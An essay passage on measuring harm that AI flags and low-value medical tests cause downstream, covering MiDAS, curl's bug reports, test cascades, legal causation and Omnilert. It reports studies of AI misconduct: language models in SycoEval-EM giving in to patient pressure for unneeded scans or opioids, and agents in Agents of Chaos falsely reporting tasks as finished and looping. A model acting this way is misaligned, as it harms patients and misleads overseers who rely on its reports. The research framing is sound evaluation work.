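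### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit claimants had committed fraud. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports the agency's own review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those fraud findings. An investigator had handled the other 22,589 after MiDAS started the case, and reviewers reversed 44% of those.

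Some of the errors had a common source. MiDAS decided cases going back as far as 2007, using records converted from an older system. A 2014 report by the firm CSG, quoted in Government Technology, warned that the original documents behind converted cases were often no longer available. The review also found cases in which an employer had reported wages by the quarter and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. The same kind of mistake can affect everyone with the same pattern of work.

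In most of the reversed cases, however, the person had received money they were not entitled to, and the program's error was to classify the overpayment as fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that state law set penalties of 400% for fraud, so someone who had received $1,000 too much through an honest mistake could face a further $4,000 in penalties.

The state also collected money from people without first hearing from them. *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (Michigan Public, 2023) describes a court order that limited the settlement to those who had to pay, or lost their tax refunds, with no chance to present evidence in their defence. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but only some of them met that condition. Michigan's error rate was very high, and the harm that the state compensated came from combining those errors with an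 automatic response. If the agency had used the program's output as a reason to question claimants, the same errors would have taken up people's time and worried them, but they would have kept their refunds. Unlike an invoice flag, a MiDAS finding was not locally benign, because it carried a penalty from the start. A company makes its invoice flags more like MiDAS findings when it lets payment software act on every flag.

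The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and a later law required a person to verify each fraud finding. The 44% reversal rate is a reason for caution about how much that requirement will help. Cases with an investigator did better than cases without one, but the agency had not assigned investigators at random, so other factors may explain part of the difference. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. A court gave final approval to the separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). A replacement computer system opened to employers in February 2026, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General MiUI Questions* now describes claimants also using it.

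### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain it. Anyone may send its developers a report of a suspected vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Like an invoice flag, a report changes nothing by itself, and the cost comes from dealing with it.

Most of the time curl's security team spent reviewing reports in 2025 was wasted. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", or worthless AI-written text, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person team between half an hour and three hours each, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. The main problem was the share of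 reports that were wrong, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports in the hope of getting fewer bad ones.

The bad reports nearly disappeared, but the load grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that since March the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If the confirmed share rises from 5% to 15% while the volume doubles, there are six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. There are also about 1.8 times as many false alarms, even though each report is more likely to be right.

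Better reports also take longer to assess, according to the slides for Stenberg's October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. A made-up function is easy to spot, but a real flaw in an odd combination of settings can take hours or days to judge. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by May the team was receiving more than one report a day and he was spending almost all his working time on them. Even at the 2025 level of effort, seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 hours of work. The project then refused all vulnerability reports for July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

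In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explained why the project cannot ignore the reports permanently. They are usually accurate, ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws, and some of the developers have contracts to supply secure releases. The project also cannot quietly drop minor vulnerabilities. If it declines to list one in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and another body can list it.

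Fixes also prompt new reports. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that as soon as the project announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to look for omissions in them and similar mistakes elsewhere. In the chain model, AI tools have raised *m* by making it easier to react to each fix. Nobody has measured by how much, and some of the new reports would have arrived without the announcement.

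A batch of 45 reports in November 2026 shows how a high score for accuracy can go with a heavy load. They came in one automated email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities and that curl had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
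| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) would have passed a check for whether they described a real defect, but only five would have passed a check for whether they described a vulnerability, as the email said. As in Michigan, the software usually found something real but put it in a category that called for a much stronger response. The single wrong report was potentially the most harmful, because a developer who trusted it would have made curl less secure.

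curl's developers have since changed the response. From October 26, 2026 they have asked people to post all but the most serious reports in public, where volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg did not expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it over more people. It has also made it simple to relabel a supposed vulnerability as an ordinary bug, and the project merged code from a record number of contributors in 2026. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws sooner. The volume has not gone away, however. Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026 mentions another 25 low-severity findings from OSS-Scanner, which the team set aside until after its next release, along with 19 confirmed vulnerabilities that were waiting for publication.

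## Low-value tests and the harm that can be attributed to them

Curl's developers know which bug report took up their afternoon, but medical records often don't show whether a stress test resulted from an earlier heart tracing. Researchers therefore compare thousands of patients who had the tracing with thousands who didn't. This can show roughly how much follow-up the tracing caused in total, even if nobody can link it to particular stress tests.

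Most of these studies concern low-value tests, which are tests whose expected benefit to the patient is nil or too small to justify them. Whether a test is low-value depends on the patient. An electrocardiogram is valuable for someone with chest pain, but of low value for someone with no symptoms who is about to have eye surgery.

Cascades are easier to interpret when they follow low-value tests. Follow-up after a useful test includes treatment that patients need, so a large amount of it may be a good sign. If a test doesn't help patients on average, the follow-up it causes is much more likely to be waste or harm, although a few patients may still benefit.

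### A test that makes surgery no safer

The evidence on testing before cataract surgery is unusually strong. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 19,557 operations to be done with or without a standard set of tests (a heart tracing and several blood tests). Every patient had a physical examination and gave a medical history. Both groups had 31.3 medical complications per 1,000 operations on the day of surgery or in the week after it.

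Cochrane's *Routine preoperative medical testing for cataract surgery* (2019), which pooled this trial with smaller ones from Brazil and Italy, counted 353 complications with routine testing and 354 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 14% reduction in the odds of a complication with testing to a 16% increase. Doctors have been slow to stop ordering these tests. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* found that at least one low-value test preceded almost half of 69,070 cataract operations in the US health system for military veterans.

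Schein and colleagues looked for problems around the time of surgery, so the equal complication rates don't show that the tests are harmless as well as useless. If a patient's tracing led to a heart catheter a month after the operation, and the catheter damaged a blood vessel, their count would not include the injury.

The trials are somewhat reassuring about delays. AHRQ, the American health research agency that sponsored the largest trial, reported that its investigators found no sign of doctors cancelling or postponing operations because of test results. Cochrane also found no difference in cancellations. A chain of events like the one that delayed Lily's minor procedure can happen, but such chains seem too rare before cataract surgery to change the averages.

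### Measuring a cascade from insurance claims

Ganguli and colleagues used insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to an insurer, to find follow-up that the trials missed. Their 2019 cataract study used a 20% sample of people in traditional Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over. The method has seven steps.

1. **Define the index test.** The researchers counted a tracing only if it took place in the run-up to surgery and the bill gave the surgery as the reason. They did not count it if the bill also mentioned a symptom such as chest pain.
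2. **Exclude people who had a reason for the test.** They removed 42,573 patients with heart disease on record in the previous year, and 5,885 whose heart tests had no clear purpose. Of the remaining 110,183 patients, 12,408 had the tracing.
3. **List the plausible follow-up events in advance.** Three physician-researchers and two cardiologists drew up a list of heart tests, treatments, specialist visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses that an odd tracing might prompt. Without a list, a researcher could pick out whatever happened to differ between the groups.
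4. **Fix the follow-up window.** This is the period after the index test during which events count. Here it was 90 days.
5. **Find a comparison group.** The other 97,775 patients had the operation with no heart test beforehand. They had no tracing to start the clock, so their 90 days began 13 days before surgery, which was the average gap between tracing and surgery in the tested group.
6. **Subtract.** The attributable event rate is the rate of follow-up events after the test minus the rate in comparable cases without it.
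7. **Adjust.** The researchers used a statistical model to allow for differences between the groups in age, sex, race, income-based insurance, chronic illnesses and place of residence.

If *E*₁ is the number of events among the *N*₁ people who had the test, and *E*₀ the number among the *N*₀ who did not, the attributable event rate per 100 people, before adjustment, is

$$100\left(\frac{E_1}{N_1}-\frac{E_0}{N_0}\right)$$

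Tested patients had 6,259 events (50.4 per 100 patients), and untested patients had 36,173 (37.0 per 100). The difference was 13.4 per 100 before adjustment and 10.9 after (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 12.1).

That figure still depends on a judgement about repeat tests. Some surgeons want a tracing from the last 30 days, so a second tracing before the operation may be a routine repeat and not a reaction to the first. Ganguli and colleagues had already left out repeats billed as preoperative. When they also left out every other heart test before surgery, the attributable rate fell to 5.1 per 100, so they report a range of 5.1 to 10.9.

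Tested patients had 50.4 follow-up events per 100, of which at most 10.9 were extra, so counting follow-up without a comparison group would have overstated the effect of the tracing more than fourfold. Similarly, 15.9% of tested patients had at least one potential cascade event, but many of them would have seen a cardiologist or had a heart test anyway.

Most of the extra events were minor. At the upper estimate, every 100 tracings led to about eight more tests, one or two more specialist visits, one more new diagnosis and 0.15 more heart catheterisations, or about one catheterisation for every 670 patients tested. A tracing can therefore lead to a catheterisation, as in the illustration Brigham and Women's Hospital used, but this is far from typical.

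### What the extra follow-up cost

A tracing cost Medicare about $51 in 2014. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the extra follow-up cost up to $565 per patient (95% confidence interval $348 to $781). Nationally, that came to about $35 million a year, roughly ten times what Medicare paid for the tracings.

The $565 in extra spending per patient is harder to trust than the count of events. Divided among 10.9 extra events per 100 patients, it comes to about $5,200 per event, which is a lot for a list made up mostly of tests and office visits. Leaving out the heart tests before surgery removed more than half of the extra events but only $6 of the spending. Nearly all of the money must therefore come from a few very expensive claims, or from higher charges for care that patients in both groups received, which would not be a cascade.

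Ganguli and colleagues found much smaller sums in their 2020 study of Medicare's annual wellness visit. They selected 75,275 people with no symptom or condition that would justify a routine heart tracing, urine test or thyroid test, and 19% had at least one of the three anyway. The table shows the adjusted results for the following 90 days.

| Routine test | Extra events per 100 people | Extra follow-up spending per person, without hospital stays |
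|---|---|---|
| Heart tracing | 6.1 | $9.62 |
| Urine test | 5.4 | $7.46 |
| Thyroid test | −1.0 | $0.02 |

The $565 figure for tracings before surgery includes hospital stays, but the $9.62 figure for tracings at check-ups does not, so the two don't show that a tracing leads to nearly 60 times as much spending before surgery. Ganguli and colleagues excluded hospital stays from the check-up totals because they were so rare and so expensive that a few could dominate the totals.

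People who had any of the three tests had an estimated $40.92 in extra hospital spending each, with a 95% confidence interval from −$50.28 to $132.13. Routine testing may therefore have saved about $50 of hospital care per person or added $132. Hospital stays, the most serious kind of follow-up, were too rare to measure well, even in a study of 75,275 people. Only 37 of the 14,017 people tested had a stay that might have been part of a cascade. Medicare's privacy rules forbid researchers to publish counts of 11 or fewer, so the number of stays after tracings alone does not appear.

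The wellness study probably missed some minor follow-up too. A test could take place up to a week after the visit, so the researchers started counting follow-up on the eighth day. In the cataract study, extra events peaked within two weeks of the tracing. If the same was true in the wellness study, part of the peak came before the count began.

### The same test in two health systems

Many older American veterans can use both the Veterans Health Administration, which runs its own hospitals, and private doctors paid by Medicare. In *Assessment of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Veterans*, Pickering, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared what the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test leads to in each system. This blood test can point to prostate cancer. The study covered 300,393 men aged 75 or over with no sign of prostate trouble, a group for whom guidelines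 advise against the test.

Over six months, men who had the test in the veterans' system received 31.2 more follow-up services per 100 men than untested men. For men tested through Medicare, the figure was 39.3. The main difference was in visits to urologists. Before adjustment, there were 23.2 visits per 100 men tested through Medicare and 14.2 per 100 tested in the veterans' system. Pickering and colleagues suggest that Medicare doctors may refer patients automatically while the veterans' doctors monitor patients themselves, or that urologists may be easier to see outside the veterans' system. In either case, the difference comes from how people in each system respond to the same test.

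Similarly, among patients in the cataract study who had the tracing, a potential cascade was somewhat more likely in areas with more cardiologists. The odds were also 26% higher when a heart specialist, rather than a primary care doctor, performed the tracing.

About a quarter of the follow-up in the PSA study took place in the system that had not done the original test. Men tested through Medicare had 20.3 further PSA tests per 100 men, and the veterans' system did about half of them, perhaps because its doctors did not know about the first test. A researcher with only one system's records would have missed the follow-up done in the other. Similarly, a company that studied its invoice agent using only its own accounts would miss the cleaning firm's overdraft, which is recorded in that firm's books.

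A raw count overstates a cascade more when the follow-up is common without the test. Men tested in the veterans' system had 45.3 prostate-related services per 100, compared with 14.4 for untested men, so about two-thirds of the raw count was attributable to the test. For heart tracings before cataract surgery, the share attributable to the test was about a fifth at most, because older people have many heart tests anyway.

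Comparisons between separate studies are much less reliable than this comparison within one. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades Following Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Pickering, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found 52.4 extra services per 100 veterans after an electrocardiogram before low-risk surgery, at $138.28 per veteran. That is about five times as many events as in the Medicare cataract study, at a quarter of the cost. It also seems to reverse the PSA result, in which Medicare produced the longer chains of follow-up. The studies covered different operations and counted and priced follow-up differently, so the gap is weak evidence about which system provides more follow-up after an electrocardiogram.

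### When tested and untested people differ

All of these estimates assume that, after adjustment, the untested group shows what would have happened to the tested group without the test. This assumption fails under confounding, when something the adjustment misses influences both who gets the test and what happens to them later. For example, a doctor might suspect heart trouble without writing it down, then order an ECG and refer the patient to a cardiologist for the same reason. When the untested group's rate of cardiology visits is subtracted from the tested group's, the cardiology visit would be counted as an effect of the ECG.

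The cataract study shows signs of this. Patients who had the tracing cost Medicare $1,707 more in total over the 90 days, three times the extra spending on the heart-related list. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that cascades may have spread into unexpected areas, or that the tested patients needed more care in ways the records did not show. Adjusting for observed differences between patients lowered the attributable rate from 13.4 to 10.9 in the cataract study, and from 8.6 to 5.4 for urine tests in the wellness study. Nobody knows how much further the rates would fall if researchers could adjust for every difference.

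*Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* (2022) examined the claims of 995,442 men aged 70 or over in private Medicare plans. Of those who had a PSA test, 62.8% had at least one follow-up service, and plans and patients spent $6 on follow-up for every $1 spent on the first test. These are raw figures with no comparison group. The most common follow-up was another PSA test, which in some cases may have been the next year's routine screening.

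The same study then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in the men's total health spending, from the year before to the year after, with the change among untested men. Spending rose by $5,980 per man in the tested group and $6,290 in the untested group, so the PSA test appears to have saved $310 per man.

A blood test that leads to biopsies and surgery is unlikely to have saved that much. The tested men were younger and healthier, and statistical weighting may not have removed the whole difference. The prostate follow-up cost $22.0 million, or about $57 per tested man, while average spending in the year after the test was over $18,000, so a slight imbalance in general health could easily outweigh the effect of the follow-up. This is a good reason to draw up a specific list of follow-up events, even though a list can miss consequences that nobody expected.

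The thyroid estimate of −1.0 events per 100 is a useful check on the method. Its confidence interval is −1.7 to −0.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A normal result may have spared some people a later test. But if the negative estimate comes from hidden differences between patients, errors of a similar size may affect the estimates for tracings and urine tests. An error of one event per 100 would not cancel either of those estimates, but it would matter a lot for a test that seemed to cause only one or two events per 100.

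Confounding is severe with the invoice agent because it flags invoices that look odd, and a clerk might have queried many of those without its help. Comparing flagged invoices with ordinary ones would therefore attribute to the flags delays that odd-looking invoices have anyway. The company can avoid this by withholding some flags at random, just as Schein and colleagues randomly chose which operations had tests beforehand.

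### From extra services to physical harm

Studies that use insurance claims to track care cascades mostly count services, which is a poor way to measure harm when a few procedures late in the cascade cause most of it. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure complications from follow-up care or its psychological and social effects.

*Five-Year Downstream Outcomes Following Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening in Older Men* (Walter, 2013) tracked men from an abnormal PSA result through biopsy and treatment to the injuries that followed. Of the men who had a prostate biopsy after an abnormal result, 468 (5.6%) had complications within seven days. Among those treated for prostate cancer, 13.6% developed new urinary incontinence and 13.7% new erectile dysfunction. Most men with an abnormal result never had a biopsy, but when a biopsy found cancer, most men were treated immediately,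 even if they were very old or ill or the cancer was low-risk.

A complication within days of a biopsy is fairly easy to attribute to the biopsy, because few men would otherwise have had the same problem that week. Incontinence and erectile dysfunction are harder to attribute to treatment, since some older men develop them without it. Without a comparison group, the 13.6% and 13.7% figures are upper limits on what treatment caused, at least for problems that the records captured.

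Combining these figures with the study of veterans gives a rough estimate of how rarely a test leads to injury. Pickering and colleagues attributed 0.3 extra biopsies to every 100 PSA tests in the veterans' system and 0.7 to every 100 through Medicare. If 5.6% of those biopsies led to complications, about two to four of every 10,000 tests would result in one. In the veterans' system, that would mean complications for about six of the 36,459 men tested. The calculation assumes that men aged 75 and over have biopsy complications as often as the men Walter followed, and it leaves out the effects of cancer treatment, which may be worse and last longer.

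An evaluator can use the same approach when the final harm is too rare to observe directly. One study gives the number of extra risky events per action, and another gives the rate of injury per risky event. For invoices, the evaluator would estimate how many extra suspensions the flags cause, then use a separate sample of suspended suppliers to estimate how often a suspension leads to missed wages. The result is less reliable the more the sampled suppliers differ from those suspended because of the flags.

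Hospital records can supply the second figure for other procedures. *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care* (Chalmers, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) examined 197,755 Medicare claims for seven inpatient procedures that may have been unnecessary. It found 1,764 patient safety events, or nearly nine per 1,000 claims, and 231 hospital-acquired conditions. These patients were already having a procedure, so the figures show how dangerous the late steps of a chain can be, but not how often a test leads to a procedure.

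### AI doctors under pressure from patients

An AI system that can order tests may start cascades of its own. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily language models agree to care that a patient doesn't need. Nineteen models played an emergency doctor, with instructions to be empathetic and to follow the relevant medical guidelines. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also played the patient, who wanted a CT scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The patient kept pressing for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed study. Three of the 19 models, again including Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by majority vote whether the doctor had given in. Their verdicts agreed closely with those of two human physicians who rated a sample of 95 conversations, and leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash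 as a judge changed no model's rate of giving in by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The models gave in anywhere from never to always over 75 conversations each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini refused every request, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to every one. The patient's tactic made little difference, but the request mattered:

| What the patient wanted | Share of conversations in which the model agreed |
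|---|---|
| CT scan for a headache | 44.0% |
| Antibiotics for a sinus infection | 37.9% |
| Opioids for back pain | 27.2% |

An overall score can be misleading. GPT-5 agreed to the scan in 52% of conversations but never agreed to opioids or antibiotics, so its overall rate was only 17.3%.

Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist requests for opioids because addiction and overdose are vivid, immediate dangers that feature heavily in their training text. The harm from an unneeded scan comes later and less predictably, for instance when an incidental finding leads to an invasive procedure. If this explanation is right, models are weakest when an action is harmless in isolation but causes harm downstream. But the experiment doesn't test the explanation. The three cases differ in many other ways, including how familiar each guideline is, and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern, agreeing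 to opioid requests slightly more often than to scan requests. A test could keep the request the same and vary only how soon the harm would appear.

Every simulated patient in the experiment applied pressure, so the results don't show how often a model would order the same scan for someone who asked once and accepted the answer. An evaluator would need that baseline to attribute the scans to pressure. Peng and colleagues ran the conversations in October 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested. The conversations end with the doctor's decision, before any scan, discovery of a lump or biopsy. The study therefore measures how often a model takes the index action, and estimating what follows would require attributable rates like those from the claims studies.

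### Charging an agent only the price of the test

A benchmark for diagnostic agents can also discourage unneeded tests by deducting each test's list price from the agent's score, so an agent that orders everything does badly. This is simple and better than treating tests as free, but the list price covers only the test itself, not its downstream effects.

The prices and follow-up costs in the wellness study show what such a score would miss:

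| Routine test | Average charge | Charge plus extra follow-up, without hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Heart tracing | $23.11 | $32.73 |
| Urine test | $4.03 | $11.49 |
| Thyroid test | $22.93 | $22.95 |

The tracing and the thyroid test have almost the same list price, so a benchmark that used list prices would penalise an agent about equally for either. With follow-up included, the tracing costs over 40% more. The urine test is still the cheapest, but follow-up brings its cost to nearly three times its list price. The benchmark could understate cost far more for a tracing before cataract surgery, counting about $51 when the upper estimate of further spending is $565.

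A benchmark's designers could add the average cost of attributable follow-up care to each test's price. They would have to choose the setting carefully, since the figure for a tracing depends on the patients, the local doctors and whether hospital stays are counted. The score would still measure only money, so a man left incontinent by treatment for a harmless cancer would count only as the cost of his operation.

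The invoice agent's flags have no direct cost. If the company scored the agent on the money it saved by catching duplicates, minus the direct cost of its flags, the agent would get the best score by flagging every invoice.

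## Harm that passes through other people's decisions

The invoice agent never suspended the cleaning firm. The purchasing manager did, and could have phoned the owner first. A company that sells such an agent could therefore argue as follows:

1. If a person freely decides to take a harmful step, that decision breaks the causal chain between the harm and whatever came before it.
2. The manager freely decided to suspend the firm.
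3. So the harm is the manager's, and not the agent's or its makers'.

By the same reasoning, harm from later tests could not be attributed to the ECG done before cataract surgery, because a doctor chose each of those tests. If the reasoning is sound, an evaluator can stop measuring harm once a person gets involved.

### When a later decision breaks the chain in law

Lawyers call a later decision of this kind an intervening act, and it sometimes ends the first person's liability. In the English case *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held in 2007 that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the man who died was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug.

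Courts have taken a different view when the person in the middle had little choice. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. Shepherd was liable because the other two had only been protecting themselves. A defendant may also be liable for harm that someone else caused deliberately, if that person's act was very likely to happen. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers guarding a group of young offenders went to bed, and the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for the damage, although the boys had chosen to cause it.

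In all three cases the first act affected the outcome. The courts disagreed about liability, depending on how free and how predictable the later act was. So the first premise is at best a rule about who should pay or be punished, and even then it has exceptions. An evaluator can't infer from it that the flag had no effect.

The flag has no effect, however, if the responder would have made the same decision without it. If the manager had already decided to drop the cleaning firm and used the flag as a pretext, the flag changed only the paperwork. The attributable event rate allows for such cases across many suppliers. If the manager suspends 1 in 100 flagged suppliers and 1 in 1,000 otherwise similar suppliers without a flag, the flags account for nine in ten suspensions of flagged suppliers. This is true regardless of how freely the manager made each decision.

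### How far people defer to automated advice

The premise that the manager decided freely is a factual claim that will be true of some responders and not others. The heroin user in *Kennedy* knew what he was injecting, but a clerk with a queue of flags and no access to the supplier's contract knows much less about the case. When the payment software holds an invoice, nobody has made a decision about it.

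Even experts with the evidence in front of them often follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have done with no advice.

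But people also often ignore software, as doctors did with most of the warnings about unnecessary tests that Levi described. This may be because following those warnings meant dropping a plan the doctors had already made, while the radiologists saw a suggestion before they had decided. The accounts clerk sees a flag before forming any view of the invoice, so clerks may respond more like the radiologists. That is only a guess, but the company can check it by showing clerks the same invoices with and without flags.

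### Cause, foreseeability and responsibility

Even if the manager did decide freely and with all the facts, the manager would not necessarily be solely responsible, because several parties can share responsibility for the same harm. The argument combines three separate questions: whether the action caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who is responsible. An evaluator has to answer the first two. The third depends on those answers and on contracts, law and what each party had agreed to do.

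Foreseeability depends on who is looking. Take the earlier example of a company whose agent raises 299 false flags a year, one in 100 of which leads to a suspension. For any single flag, a suspension is unlikely. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one suspension during the year is

$$1-0.99^{299}\approx 0.95$$

An agent that looks at one invoice at a time has a 1% risk of causing harm with each, while the company that deployed it can be nearly certain of harm across all the invoices. The developer may foresee less than the company if it doesn't know that the payment software holds flagged bills, or more if other customers have already complained.

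Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted each event. An evaluator can do the same, but should get the forecast from people who have not seen the outcome, since almost any chain of events looks predictable afterwards. A harm that nobody could have foreseen still belongs in the count of what the flags caused, though it is weaker evidence that the agent or its makers should have acted differently.

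The seller's argument is partly right. The manager had a duty to check, and blaming the software could let the manager escape that duty. A developer who felt responsible for every misuse of a correct flag might also build an agent that doesn't report real duplicates. These are reasons to assign responsibility carefully, but the measurement should still include the suspension.

### A snack packet in Baltimore County

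On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. He put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, several police officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. Omnilert, a program that searches the school's camera images for firearms, had misidentified it as a gun.

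The district runs Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. When the program detects a possible gun, safety staff at the district review the alert and either validate or cancel it, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Other administrators and staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman:

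| Time (p.m.) | What happened | What the people acting knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert issued the alert | – |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department cancelled it | They had reviewed the alert and found no threat |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school | She knew of the alert but not the cancellation |
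| After 7:17 | That officer called the local precinct, because it was after school hours | The officer had the principal's report |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer arrived | The officer had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal, Kate Smith, passed on the alert eleven minutes after three people had cancelled it. One of the three worked with the police department, yet officers still drove to the school in response to a reported gun. A district spokesperson acknowledged that Smith was at first unaware of the cancellation, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*.

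The message also became more certain as people passed it on. Omnilert's alerts concern objects, and the district has people review them because an object may not be a gun. By 7:23, the message described an armed person instead of an object awaiting review. Police defended their response, and WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports on video of officers doubting the alert.

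The software was a cause of the harm, because without the alert the principal would have had nothing to report. The practice of sending unreviewed alerts to school staff was also a cause, because if the alert had gone only to the reviewers, the software's mistake would have ended at 7:06.

The district, at least, could have foreseen this general kind of harm. It had set up a review because it expected false alarms, but it was also sending unreviewed alarms to people who could call the police, and one of them was likely to do so eventually. How much Omnilert's makers could have foreseen depends on what they knew about the district's mailing lists and procedures.

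Neither the principal nor the patrol officers made the kind of informed choice that broke the chain of causation in *Kennedy*. The principal lacked the one fact that mattered, and failing to act on a gun alert that proved real would have been a terrible mistake. Julian Jones, a councilman who had asked for a review of the incident, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes come from "multiple failure points". The company, the district, the principal and the police could all bear part of the responsibility. The remedies announced in the joint statement were reminders, annual training, counselling and an instruction that administrators contact the district's safety or schools director with any concerns, none of which changes who receives an alert before anyone has reviewed it.

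A test of Omnilert's image recognition would have recorded one false positive here, while a test that included the reviewers would have recorded a success, because they cancelled the alert within two minutes. Neither test would have followed the copy of the alert that led to the harm. The invoice agent could fail in the same way if its notices go to both the clerk and the purchasing manager. If the manager has read only the first email, the supplier could lose its other payments over a query the clerk has already cleared. An evaluator should therefore record whether a correction reached each responder before that responder acted. Benchmarks that leave out notifications, such as Agent-Diff, can't measure this.

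One episode can't show how often such alerts go wrong. The joint statement mentions cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but gives no number for those cases or for false alarms.

### When the next decision belongs to another agent

If the responder is also an AI agent, no person has chosen the harmful step, so the seller cannot argue that the harm belongs to someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines, and that shared chat servers with people and other agents. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks. Much of the study consisted of deliberate attempts to break the agents, but some problems came from everyday use.

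One agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same emails because nobody had specified when it should stop. The researchers took several days to get the instruction right. They told the agent to devise a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

That repair is enough when the other correspondent is a person, because people eventually stop replying. Two agents that each answer every unread email would not stop, since each answer is a new unread email for the other. Each reply would still look polite and harmless in its own trajectory. In the chain model, *m* is 1 in this case.

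In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A false report like that undermines any decision based on it. If the invoice agent reported that it had withdrawn a flag that was still in place, a clerk or a second agent could reason correctly from the report and still leave the cleaning firm unpaid.

Shapira and colleagues also observed action loops and the spread of unsafe practices from one agent to another. They set out to show that such failures can occur and did not estimate how often they do. They also did not follow the security advice for their software, which is not meant for several users at once. The agents acted on their own less than the researchers had expected. They tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently, and people started most of the actions, so most chains of actions in that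 laboratory still involved a person.

### Indirect harm in the EU AI Act

European law already counts some harm that passes through another person's decision. Under the EU AI Act, a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
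- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement of EU law.

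The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what "indirectly" means. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. In each of the Commission's four examples of indirect harm, a person or organisation acts after the software does. In one, a system misreads a medical image and a physician then makes the wrong diagnosis. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks an applicant as unreliable and the applicant is refused a loan. For reporting purposes, then, the Commission still treats the harm in the first example as an indirect result of the system's error, even though a physician made the diagnosis.

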